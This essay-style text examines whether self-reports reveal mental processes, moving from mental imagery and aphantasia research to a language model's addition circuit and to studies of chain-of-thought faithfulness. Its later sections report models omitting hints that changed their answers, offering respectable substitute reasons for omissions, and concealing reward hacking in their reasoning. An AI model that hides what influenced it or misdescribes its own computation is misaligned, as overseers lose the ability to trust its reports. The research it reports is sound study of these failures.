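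The time participants took to answer "same" correctly rose linearly with the angle between the two objects, from about 1 second when the orientations matched to between 4 and 6 seconds at 180 degrees, depending on the person. That is a rate of roughly 60 degrees per second. Rotations in depth took no longer than rotations in the plane of the page, although only rotations in depth change the shape of the drawing.

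All eight participants said they had imagined one object turning until it lined up with the other. They also said they could not turn it faster than a certain speed, and that turning it around one axis was as easy as around another. The measured times agree with all of this and are free of the mistakes people make when they describe their own minds, so this is a real success for self-report. But the times are evidence of how long the process took and what it depended on, not that anything like a picture was turning.

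Kosslyn, Reiser and Ball (1978), in *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information*, had 11 students memorise a map of an imaginary island with seven landmarks, including a hut, a well and a lake. The students practised until they could draw every landmark within 0.64 centimetres of its true position. They then pictured the map, focused on one landmark, and heard a word. If the word named another landmark, they imagined a black speck flying straight to it and pressed a button when it arrived. Each of the 21 pairs of landmarks was a different distance apart, and the correlation between distance and average response time was 0.97.

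Another group also began by focusing on a landmark, but only had to decide as quickly as possible whether the second object was on the map. For them, the correlation between distance and response time was 0.09. Distance therefore mattered only when people consulted their images. In a separate experiment with rows of letters, response times rose with distance even when the number of letters in between stayed the same, which we would not expect if people were working through a list. Kosslyn and colleagues concluded that images are "quasi-pictorial", meaning that they preserve distances in the same way as the experience of seeing a picture does.

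Several students said they had slowed down over short distances because four of the landmarks were crowded together, but the response times showed no such slowing. Yet the researchers used self-reports to decide whose data to include, leaving out two people who said they had followed the imagery instructions less than 75 per cent of the time. So the response times were not a wholly independent check on what people said about their images.

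In 1981, Zenon Pylyshyn, a critic of picture theories, offered a different explanation of the scanning times. As Borst and Kosslyn (2008) describe it, people have tacit knowledge of how vision works, which they can use without putting it into words. This includes knowing that looking from one place to another takes longer if the places are further apart. When asked to imagine scanning a map, they simulate what seeing it would be like, including how long it would take. If Pylyshyn is right, the scanning times reflect what people know about seeing and don't show what format their images have. His explanation also fits the group whose times did not depend on distance, because nobody had asked them to imagine scanning anything.

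None of the students in the map experiment said they had suspected its hypothesis, even after the researchers explained it. This is evidence against deliberate play-acting, but people can use tacit knowledge without noticing. Borst and Kosslyn's later finding is harder for Pylyshyn to explain. The rates at which people scanned mental images were highly correlated with their rates in perceptual tasks. A general belief that longer distances take longer to scan would not produce this correlation, though people's tacit knowledge of their own scanning speed might. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most cognitive scientists now accept mental rotation and scanning as real processes, though the dispute over the format of mental images continues.

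### How a description can mimic a picture

The psychologist John Anderson argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978) that neither side could win with evidence of this kind. He treated a picture as an array whose positions represent positions in space. The rival theories used propositions, which are abstract statements that can be true or false and do not depend on any particular wording.

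Anderson started from the premise that the format of a mental representation doesn't predict behaviour by itself. A grid of dots in the head causes no behaviour until some process uses it, so an experiment can only test a representation together with a process. Suppose a picture theory correctly predicts how people respond in some task. In this theory, an encoding process E turns the stimulus S into an internal picture, a process T transforms that picture, and a decoding process D turns the result into a response. The predicted response is D(T(E(S))).

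Now take a translation f that turns each picture into its own description, and a reverse translation f⁻¹ that recovers the picture without loss. With these one can build a description theory that makes the same predictions:

1. Encode the stimulus as the description of the picture that the first theory would have used: E\*(S) = f(E(S)).
2. To process a description x, translate it back into a picture, apply the original process, and translate the result into a description: T\*(x) = f(T(f⁻¹(x))).
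3. To respond, translate the final description into a picture and apply the original decoding: D\*(x) = D(f⁻¹(x)).

Combining the parts gives D\*(T\*(E\*(S))) = D(T(E(S))), because each f⁻¹ cancels the f next to it. The two theories therefore predict the same response to every stimulus, however many transformations the task requires. In the adding networks, the table Q served as f.

A theory that keeps translating descriptions back into pictures looks like a picture theory itself. Anderson answered that the recipe only proves that a mimicking process exists, and that a simpler one will often do the same job. He worked through an experiment in which people decide whether a tilted letter is normal or mirror-reversed. As with the cube figures, people seem to turn the letter upright before they answer.

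| Stage | Picture theory | Description theory |
|---|---|---|
| Encode the letter | Store a grid of filled and empty squares | Store statements about the letter's lines, how they join, and its angle of tilt |
| Bring it upright | Rotate the grid by a small angle, over and over | Change the stated angle by the same small amount, over and over |
| Answer | Count the squares that match a stored upright letter | Compare the statements with a stored description |

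Both theories predict that the time needed to bring a tilted letter upright increases linearly with the angle of tilt. If both processes run at 60 degrees per second, a letter tilted by 60 degrees takes 1 second under either theory, and one tilted by 120 degrees takes 2 seconds.

Kosslyn and James Pomerantz had objected that a description gives no reason for gradual turning, since one could turn an object upside down by swapping "left" with "right" and "top" with "bottom". Anderson replied that a picture gives no reason for it either, because a computer can redraw a grid at 180 degrees as easily as at 1 degree. Each theory predicts the response times only by adding the assumption that turning happens in small steps.

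Reports about images are responses too, so the proof applies to them. Someone who says "I can see the letter turning" would say the same thing under either theory. Anderson pointed out that a computer program could generate these reports from a store of propositions. He thought it a common fallacy to explain data that have some property by assuming a representation that has it too. He asked whether, if a man tells us his mind is swarming with ideas, we should assume that he has a mental representation of a swarm of bees. Anderson also remarked, from an informal count, that people who doubted picture theories tended to experience little picture-like imagery themselves. If so, some theorists may have been generalising from their own introspection, much as the professors in Würzburg and America had.

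### What could separate the theories

Anderson's proof requires a translation between the states of rival theories that loses nothing. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, denied that there is such a translation, among other objections, and argued that a difference in representation can make a qualitative difference to performance. A case that Anderson discusses for another purpose illustrates how mimicry can fail. Nobody can recover north and south from a table of the distances between cities, so a person who had only the table could not say which of two cities lies further north, while someone with a map could. Anderson believed that mental pictures and propositions avoid this problem because a complete enough description can capture everything in a picture. That is plausible for the grid in his example, but his proof needs it to be true of the representations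 that people actually use.

Pylyshyn (1988) rejected the argument too, although he favoured descriptions himself. In his talk *Rules and Representations*, he maintained that two theories can predict the same behaviour and still make different claims about what happens inside a person, and that one of those claims can be true even if nobody yet knows how to test it. He also thought psychologists already had evidence about internal steps, because they can treat response time as a measure of how much computation a task requires. If two theories both predict response times correctly, one from an equation and the other from the number of operations, psychologists will prefer the second.

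Anderson's mimic can meet part of this demand, since it goes through a matching step for every step of the original. But in the version his proof guarantees, every step includes two translations as well as the original process, so the mimic can take the same time as the original only if it computes everything faster. Anderson acknowledged that he had to assume this extra speed, and that knowledge of the brain might one day rule it out. For tilted letters, the mimic can avoid the problem by simply changing an angle, but the proof does not show that every task has such a shortcut.

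According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most observers have concluded that the equivalence is not very important. Many philosophers of science hold that any theory can fit any evidence if its defenders may add whatever assumptions they like, and scientists routinely reject theories that need too many. This is a good reason to think psychology can choose between theories of imagery, but it doesn't make the self-report evidence for one theory over another. If we prefer a picture theory because it is simpler, we are relying on its simplicity, not on what the person said about the image.

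Anderson thought that simplicity and efficiency might show whether the mind uses one format or several, but not which formats they are. He looked to the brain for that. He thought that if someone found a grid on its surface that corresponded to the object a person was imagining, it would be unreasonable to keep doubting that the brain held a picture. The evidence available in 1978 was much less direct. Studies of brain damage suggested that the right hemisphere was better at spatial tasks and the left at verbal ones. But knowing where the brain handles spatial tasks does not show which format it uses, since the right hemisphere could be better at them because it stores descriptions of what we see, or because it holds the procedures for using those descriptions.

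### Images that people say they do not have

Functional magnetic resonance imaging tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. Researchers can train the equivalent of a probe on these measurements to identify what someone is seeing or imagining, which they call decoding. The primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, is an obvious place to try it. Its surface maps the visual field, with each half represented on the opposite side of the brain.

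People with aphantasia say that they cannot form visual images at will. Researchers usually identify them by self-report, using a questionnaire about how vivid their images are, but there is other evidence too. *Missing images*, a paper on memory in aphantasia and blindness, notes that the pupils of people with aphantasia contract less than other people's during imagery tasks, and that their attempts to imagine something have less effect on what they perceive next. In *A cognitive profile of multi-sensory imagery, memory and dreaming in aphantasia*, Dawes, Keogh and colleagues (2020) interpreted existing research as suggesting that people with aphantasia really lack visual images and are not just unaware of having them.

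People with aphantasia can say whether strawberries or cherries are a darker red, and can do many tasks that seem to call for imagery, including mental rotation. They may represent the information in a different format from other people, as Anderson's argument allows, or in the same format but with a different experience. Neither their answers on these tasks nor their reports of their experience can show which is true.

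Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, scanned people with and without aphantasia while they looked at patterns and while they tried to imagine them. The researchers used activity in the primary visual cortex to decode what people were trying to imagine, and this worked equally well in both groups. Even in people who reported no image, the visual cortex contained information about the pattern they were trying to imagine.

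The form of that information differed between the groups. In people with ordinary imagery, the signals were on the opposite side of the brain from the imagined pattern, as they are in vision, but in people with aphantasia they were on the same side. Cross-decoding, which tests whether what a classifier learns carries over between seeing and imagining, worked for people with ordinary imagery but not for people with aphantasia. The visual cortex of people with aphantasia also responded more weakly to patterns they actually saw.

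Equal decoding accuracy reveals little about format, as with the two adding networks, where a probe could recover the sum from both. Cross-decoding is more informative, because it succeeds only if seeing and imagining produce similar patterns of activity. A failure is harder to interpret, because the weaker response to visible patterns in people with aphantasia may have given the classifier too little to learn from, even if the patterns were similar. But a weak signal would not explain why the activity was on the unexpected side.

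Research on memory supports the finding that visual cortex can hold such information without a reported image. In *Working memory signals in early visual cortex*, researchers used brain activity to reconstruct pictures that people were briefly holding in memory, and did so equally accurately for people with strong and weak imagery. The decoded information also closely reflected how precisely people remembered the pictures, which is some evidence that the brain uses it, although only an intervention could confirm this. *Aphantasia*, a conference abstract, reports that researchers could decode the orientation of remembered stripes in all four participants, three of whom had aphantasia. Neither result replicates the finding about imagined patterns, since remembering something just seen is a different task. Imaging work with sounds is less supportive, because researchers could use activity in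 early visual cortex to decode what people with aphantasia were hearing, but not what they were trying to imagine.

Joel Pearson, who co-authored both Chang's paper and the 2020 paper by Dawes and colleagues, now thinks that people with aphantasia do have "images of a sort". In *Mind blindness decoded* (2025), a press release from his university, UNSW, he suggests that these images are too weak or distorted to become conscious. If he is right, people with aphantasia have a visual representation that their reports leave out. *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery* (Scholz, Monzel and Liu, 2025) argues instead that the signals found by Chang and colleagues, and similar ones in other studies, should not count as unconscious imagery because they lack the resemblance to perception that imagery usually has. If that is correct, people with aphantasia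 are right to say that they have no images, and their visual cortex holds the information in some other form.

The evidence so far fits Scholz and colleagues' description somewhat better. If the images were only too weak, we would expect them to be harder to decode, and they were not. "Distorted" is closer to the data, but an image too distorted to resemble seeing is hardly different from what Scholz and colleagues describe. Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "image". People with aphantasia have images if the word means any activity in the visual cortex that is specific to the imagined thing, but they probably don't if it means activity that resembles seeing.

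When people with aphantasia say that they see nothing in their mind's eye, they are describing their experience, and a brain scan cannot prove them wrong about that. Their reports also carry information about the brain, since people who gave different reports had different brain activity. But researchers needed a scanner to find out what the difference was. Nobody could have inferred from "I see nothing" that the visual cortex held information about the pattern, or from "I see it clearly" that the activity resembled the activity of seeing.

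## A model describing how it adds two numbers

Researchers with a language model's weights can record every activation exactly, unlike scientists using a brain scanner, so their main difficulty is working out what the numbers mean. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues tried to do this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). One of their examples is the sum 36 + 59, which the model gets right without writing out any working.

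After the model answered "95", the researchers asked how it got that. It replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), "carried the 1", and then added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9), which is the method children learn at school. When the researchers traced how the model had produced its answer, they found that it had used a different method.

### From 36 + 59 to 95

The model adds the numbers along parallel pathways. One estimates the size of the sum, and another computes its last digit. Each pathway consists of features, which are patterns of activity that respond to a recognisable property, such as a number ending in 9. The table uses the researchers' approximate labels.

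| Step | Size pathway | Last-digit pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Register a number to add | Something near 57 | Something ending in 9 |
| Look up the combination | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| Register a property of the sum | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. Nothing in this circuit adds 3 and 5 or carries a 1 from the ones column to the tens column. The 9 in 95 comes from the estimate of size. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on the method, counts three pathways because the model makes both a coarse and a finer estimate of size.

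Ameisen and colleagues also explain why the lookup step is there. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. A feature that directly detected digits summing to 5 would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 together have the same four inputs, so if both of the first two totals pass the threshold, at least one of the other two must pass it too. The feature would then also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. The model avoids this by having features for particular combinations of digits, which later features can pool.

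The model has therefore memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people have, and its explanation was roughly right about combining 6 and 9. But the researchers found nothing matching the other steps it described, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

### How the researchers traced the circuit

A single unit in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so a list of active units explains very little. The researchers therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's multilayer perceptrons using a large set of features. A multilayer perceptron is the part of each transformer layer that processes the information at each token, while the attention component moves information between tokens. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which only about 235 were active at a typical token.

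Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. For addition, they were more thorough and ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, then plotted which sums activated each feature. On these plots, a feature that responds to the size of the sum appears as a diagonal band, and one that responds to last digits appears as a regular grid.

Putting the transcoder in place of the perceptrons gives a replacement model. To study one prompt, the researchers hold attention fixed at the pattern it had in the original model and add error terms, which make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one. They then calculate how strongly each active feature pushes each later feature up or down. An attribution graph is a diagram of these influences, with arrows leading from the tokens of the prompt to the answer. The strength of the arrow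 from feature s to feature t is

Aₛₜ = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activity of s and wₛₜ is the weight of the connection between them. The arrows leading into a feature add up to its total input. If arrows of 6, 3 and −1 lead into it, for example, its input is 8. A full graph can contain millions of arrows, so a program removes the least influential ones and the researchers group similar features by hand.

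With its error terms, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on the chosen prompt. This is not evidence that the graph is correct, because the error terms absorb whatever the transcoder fails to capture, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues more broadly that even a transcoder that always matched the original's output might have parts that correspond to nothing in the original. The copying and early-adding networks had the same problem, but here it affects the researchers' instrument instead of the model's report. To get around it, the researchers have to intervene on the original model.

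### Changing the digits inside the model

Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activity of each group of features in the graph in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself and recorded the effects on later features and the answer. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 suppressed the rest of the last-digit pathway but left the estimate of size mostly intact. Reversing the features for the rough size of either number suppressed the estimate but did not affect the last-digit pathway. The graph had predicted this separation, which is hard to reconcile with the schoolbook method, where the tens digit depends on the carry from the ones column.

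The answers are harder to interpret. When the "ends in 6" features were reversed, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the ones column. But when the "ends in 9" features were reversed, it answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 would have given 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into "such numerology".

The answer 98 does not show which of the two methods the model used. A model using the schoolbook method would also have answered 98, because 9 + 9 carries a 1 just as 6 + 9 does. A model that picked the number nearest to 92 that ends in 8 would have answered 88. Ameisen and colleagues attribute the 9 in 98 to the other signals about the sum's size, so "near 92" must be a simplified description of how the model gets the tens digit.

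A better test used text that does not look like arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found the lookup feature for 6 and 9 active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995, and the model predicted 1995. When the researchers swapped in the lookup feature for 9 and 9, it predicted 1998. Their account of the feature implied that the last digit should change to 8, so the experiment could easily have proved them wrong, unlike Roxanne's checks of her fuel gauge.

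### Where the tracing could be wrong

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are the successes. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of about 22 per cent. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the replacement model for a smaller, 18-layer model without error terms, it chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts.

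They also compared how strongly one feature influences another in the graphs with the measured effect of switching features off. The correlation was 0.72, but predictions were much worse for effects many layers away. The graphs do not explain why attention moves information where it does, and the labels can be wrong. The researchers had mistakenly thought the lookup feature for 6 and 9 detected sums ending in 5 when they judged it from example texts alone.

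These weaknesses matter more for the claim that the model does not carry than for the claim that it estimates size and looks up last digits, which the interventions support well. The evidence against carrying is mainly that no carry appears in the graph, and the error terms could contain one. Lindsey and colleagues concede, about another piece of arithmetic, that they cannot rule out computations their method does not reveal. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) also notes that several different circuits may account for the same behaviour, so finding one does not exclude others.

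Researchers have had trouble locating the carry in other models. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes an experiment that swapped activations in a Llama model between sums that needed a carry and sums that did not. The answers changed as expected, but the researchers had probably located the tens digit of the answer instead of the carry, because in all these pairs the tens digit changed whenever the carry did. The method failed completely on randomly chosen pairs, where this was no longer always true.

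In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) trained probes that could read carries from the activations of Olmo-3, an openly available model. He then tried to flip the carry by intervening on the activations, which should have changed one digit of the answer and left the others alone. One technique produced the predicted answer in at most 12.5 per cent of 64 test pairs, and another never did. The model may spread the carry over its activations in a way these techniques miss, or it may not use the information the probes read. Dalton considers the results of Lindsey and colleagues suggestive but not definitive evidence about the algorithms inside large models.

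Mistakes in addition don't reliably show how a model adds either. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) treats a digit that is one too low as a sign that the model lost a carry, assuming that it otherwise adds digits correctly. But a circuit like Claude 3.5 Haiku's, which doesn't carry, could answer 85 instead of 95 because its estimate of the sum's size was slightly low.

A different method provides some support. Ameisen and colleagues cite earlier work by Nikankin and colleagues, who examined a model's own neurons without a transcoder and concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many of them much like the features in the table. An artefact of the transcoder would not appear in the neurons, so the agreement is some evidence that the features are not artefacts, like the agreement between Hacking's two microscopes. The two teams are not fully independent, though, because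 Ameisen and colleagues borrowed their way of plotting features from the earlier study. Models may also add in different ways. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes a more orderly, layer-by-layer process in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, though it does not equate this process with the human algorithm.

### Why the explanation follows the textbook

We should expect the model's method and its explanation to differ because of how it learned each. When a model learns to predict what follows "36 + 59 =", training adjusts the weights to make "95" more probable, regardless of which circuit does this. This training doesn't compare the circuit with the model's explanations. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, suggests that the model learned its explanations by simulating ones that people had written.

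This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it directly. They did check that the model added the same way in the conversation as when given the bare sum. A graph traced back from "95" in the conversation contained the same kinds of features. They did not report a graph traced back from the words "carried the 1", which might have shown whether the adding circuit influenced the explanation. Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It?* that an explanation can omit a cause even if the computation behind the explanation used it. So the inaccurate reply about carrying does not by itself prove that the model had no access to how it added.

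Even if the reply had been true, it would have been poor evidence of how the model adds. Like the observers in the job-applicant experiment, anyone who had been to school could have predicted it without knowing anything about the model.

One could object that the model interpreted the question as asking how to add 36 and 59, so its answer made no false claim about itself. Teachers who ask "How did you get that?" often want students to show that the answer is right, and the model gave a valid demonstration. The question did not specify that it was about the model's internal processing, and a person who had reached 95 by estimating might well have answered the same way.

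This objection is fair about the wording, but the reply was in the first person and the past tense, so most users would take it as a description of what had happened. If the model was only demonstrating the sum, it was not reporting on its activations, and the reply is still not evidence of how it got the answer.

The same words can be more accurate when a model writes them before its answer. Dalton had Olmo-3 write out its working, then blocked the model's attention to one step at a time. In the versions with more training, blocking a step that used a carry changed the model's later predictions more than blocking a random step did. A written carry can therefore affect the rest of a calculation, even though Dalton could not control the carry by changing the model's activations. Claude 3.5 Haiku had no written carry to use because the researchers told it to answer in one word.

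### Explaining skills that no textbook covers

A model can always give a stock explanation of how it adds. In *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, Ryd (2026) looked at what models say about skills that may have no stock explanation. He trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, to do four tasks in a single forward pass (one run through the layers, with no written reasoning beforehand), then asked them to explain what they had done.

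The easiest task was to sort four to eight numbers into increasing order. In the lookup task, each example had one table that matched Greek letters to numbers and another that matched numbers to colours. Given two letters, the model had to find their numbers, subtract the smaller from the larger, and name the colour for the result. If alpha was 9 and beta was 4, it had to give the colour for 5. The instructions never mentioned subtraction. The tables changed with every example, so the model could not memorise the answers.

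The third task was Hot Square Capture, a game Ryd had made up. Two players each have one piece on a four-by-four board and move it one square at a time. A piece can capture only from "hot" squares, which form a chequerboard pattern. The last task was to find the first move in chess puzzles.

After each answer, Ryd asked the model to justify it. In a separate conversation, he asked for the rules of each task except chess. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, graded the replies against the correct rules. Accuracy rose with training on all four tasks, but explanation scores did not rise with it for chess and Hot Square Capture. The models typically produced made-up reasons that contradicted the rules of the game. One such reason was that a move was valid if the square between the two pieces was hot.

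Both models could usually explain sorting, though they sometimes claimed to have sorted the numbers alphabetically. Even the correct explanations are weak evidence of introspection, because the sorted list was already in the model's context when it justified its answer, and increasing order is the obvious guess. Ryd saw how misleading correct explanations can be in a variant of the lookup task in which the model had to add the two numbers. The trained model often stated the rule correctly, but it had guessed the same rule about as often before training, when it could not have been reporting the skill because it had not yet learned it.

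Ryd expected the models to explain themselves better if they learned Hot Square Capture while reasoning in words. He trained them again with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and let them write freely before each move. Both learned to play well, but their written reasoning was incoherent or illegible, and neither could state the correct rules. Before training, both had said they did not know the game. Afterwards, Llama gave false rules, while gpt-oss-20b still said it did not know them.

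*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes something similar in a model that learned noughts and crosses by reinforcement learning. One board had six empty squares and a single O. The model wrote that there were two Os and one empty square but then made the best possible move, so its choice evidently did not depend on that description.

Ryd's study compares explanations with the rules of each task, without examining the model's activations. It assumes that a model that performs well must be using something like those rules. This is reasonable for the lookup task, where it is hard to see how a model could find the right colour without subtracting. The assumption is less secure for Hot Square Capture, which has only 480 positions. A model might learn good moves for them without representing the rule about hot squares, and would then have no such rule to report.

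Ryd also found that the models had learned their tasks very narrowly and did notably worse on slight variations, such as inserting a number into an already sorted list. The long training on chess had damaged their ability to say anything coherent about chess, so their bad explanations there may reflect a general loss of language rather than a failure of introspection.

He suggests rewarding the chess model for correctly describing the board and the effects of its move, then testing whether it also gets better at unrelated introspection tasks. He has not tried this. The second test would matter because an explanation could describe the board and the move's effects correctly without giving the reason for the move. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) more directly trains models on what interpretability tools have found inside them.

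## Hints hidden in exam questions

Researchers can test a model's explanation without looking inside the model if they control something that influences its answer. One way is to plant a hint in an exam question, much as Nisbett and Wilson planted word pairs in their students' memories. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, follows the usual procedure:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question without a hint and record the answer.
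2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many chains of thought in those cases acknowledge the hint.

Researchers call the resulting percentage a faithfulness rate. If a model switches to C and explains its answer with a page of chemistry that never mentions the professor, it has probably left out what caused the switch.

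Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. In one of their tests, described in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), every worked example the model saw had the correct option in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B for new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. Their explanations never mentioned the position, and when it led the models to a wrong answer, they wrote detailed arguments for that answer.

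Companies have since trained reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested two of these models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25 per cent of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 per cent. According to Young, the chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it.

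Chen and colleagues also studied reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards in training by exploiting a flaw in how answers are scored. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, their chains of thought mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time. Training that rewards only the final answer does not reward a model for mentioning how it reached that answer.

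### Allowing for chance

Some answers would change even without a hint, because a model can answer the same question differently the second time. Suppose we ask 1,000 questions with four options each, and every hint points to an option the model did not choose at first. With the hint, 300 answers switch to the hinted option and 60 switch to one of the other two. If chance switches are spread evenly, each of those two options received about 30, so we should expect that chance also caused about 30 of the 300 switches to the hinted option and that the hint caused the other 270 or so.

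Now suppose that 108 of the 300 chains of thought acknowledge the hint. The raw rate is 108 / 300 = 36 per cent. If none of the chance switches came with an acknowledgement, the corrected rate is 108 / 270 = 40 per cent. For questions with n options, the formula is

corrected rate = acknowledgements / (switches to the hint − other switches / (n − 2))

Chen and colleagues made a correction of this kind, but it assumes that chance switches are spread evenly. That assumption may fail when the hint points to the correct answer, because a model that got the question wrong the first time may get it right the second time without any help. Asking the question several times without the hint would measure how often this happens. Young avoided the problem by making every hint point to a wrong answer.

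The correction works only for the group as a whole. In the example, 192 chains of thought do not acknowledge the hint. The model did not use the hint in about 30 of them, but we cannot tell which ones.

### Rates for newer models

Young tested 12 models with openly available weights, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of those cases (69.7 per cent). The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and were almost unrelated to model size.

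The difference between 25 or 39 per cent in the first study and about 70 in the second is weak evidence that faithfulness has risen, because DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies and its score also went up, from 39 to 74.8 per cent. Young suggests that this is because his hints were more explicit, his judge counted more things as an acknowledgement, and the model itself may have been updated.

The choice of judge alone can make a large difference to the results. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 cases in other ways. One method searched for phrases such as "the professor said" and had three language models vote on the cases without a match. In another, stricter method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain of thought relied on the hint to reach its answer.

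| What the hint claimed | Cases | Pipeline | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |
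| All five | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Almost every chain of thought mentioned the professor, but only about half presented the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. The ranking of the models also changed, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the pipeline and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4.

How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

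Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They used cues about the user's preferences, such as being liberal or conservative, rather than about exam answers. Some cues stated the preference outright, while others left the model to infer it from emails or browsing history. The researchers put each cue either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool. They counted a case only if the model took a side when given the cue but not without it.

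In all 15 models, the chain of thought was less likely to include a decision to tailor the answer when the cue came through a tool instead of a user message. It was also less likely to include one when the model had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed it by at most 7 points. This is worrying for models that work as agents, because they get much of their information from files and tools.

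These studies show that models released in 2026 can still fail to mention what influenced their answers. The studies used different hints, judges and definitions, so their results do not establish whether models have become more faithful over time.

### What users see and what they get when they ask

Many users see only the final answer and not the chain of thought. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where models had followed one. The words appeared in both texts in 32.4 per cent of cases, only in the chain of thought in 55.4 per cent, only in the answer in 0.5 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. GPT-OSS-120B followed hints 819 times without using one of these words in an answer. A keyword search is crude, and some of the words, such as "consistent" and "source", could easily appear for other reasons.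 Still, the final answer was usually less informative than the chain of thought.

Asking a model directly does not reliably reveal what its written reasoning leaves out. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), Hao, Chen and colleagues asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Albert Einstein normally appeared over 99 per cent of the time. The researchers then inserted a reason for leaving him out into the model's chain of thought and let the model continue. Some reasons were mild, such as the misuse of his name by pseudoscientific groups, and others extreme, such as hatred of humans. Across 50 such lists, the expected item now appeared in only 7 to 44 per cent of answers, depending on the model and the type of reason.

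Hao and colleagues then asked the models why the item was missing. The models gave the inserted reason in 14 to 71 per cent of replies when that reason was mild, but in only 1 to 18 per cent when it was extreme. In the other replies, they typically gave a more respectable reason, such as wanting a range of scientific fields.

The true disclosure rates may be somewhat higher. There were as many follow-up questions as answers with an inserted reason, so the follow-ups seem to include cases where the model had kept the item and so had no omission to explain. This would affect DeepSeek-R1 most, because it kept the item most often. But it could not explain the low rate for Qwen3-8B, which left out the item over 90 per cent of the time when given an extreme reason and disclosed that reason in 1 per cent of replies.

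### What a missing hint means

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because a few paragraphs cannot describe everything that happens in a network. They generated many explanations for each question to see whether any mentioned the hint. With a professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90 per cent for gemma-3-4b-it, but below 50 per cent for two Llama models. When the hint was in metadata or marked with black squares, generating more explanations made little difference.

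The 90 per cent figure could arise even if most explanations left out the hint. If each explanation had an independent 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would produce at least one mention about 89 per cent of the time, but a user who read only one explanation would see no mention of it in 87 per cent of cases.

Zaman and Srivastava's other main finding, which is stronger, is that a hint can affect the answer through the chain of thought without being mentioned there. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to write down only the facts that favour option C, and those facts might then lead it to choose C. The written reasoning would be a real part of the process rather than a story made up afterwards, but the reader would not learn why the model had picked those facts.

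### What the hint test can verify

After the correction for chance, a switch in the answers is good evidence that the hint influenced them. This evidence comes from comparing answers to two versions of a question, so a misleading explanation cannot distort it. The test doesn't require access to activations, so anyone who can question a model can run it.

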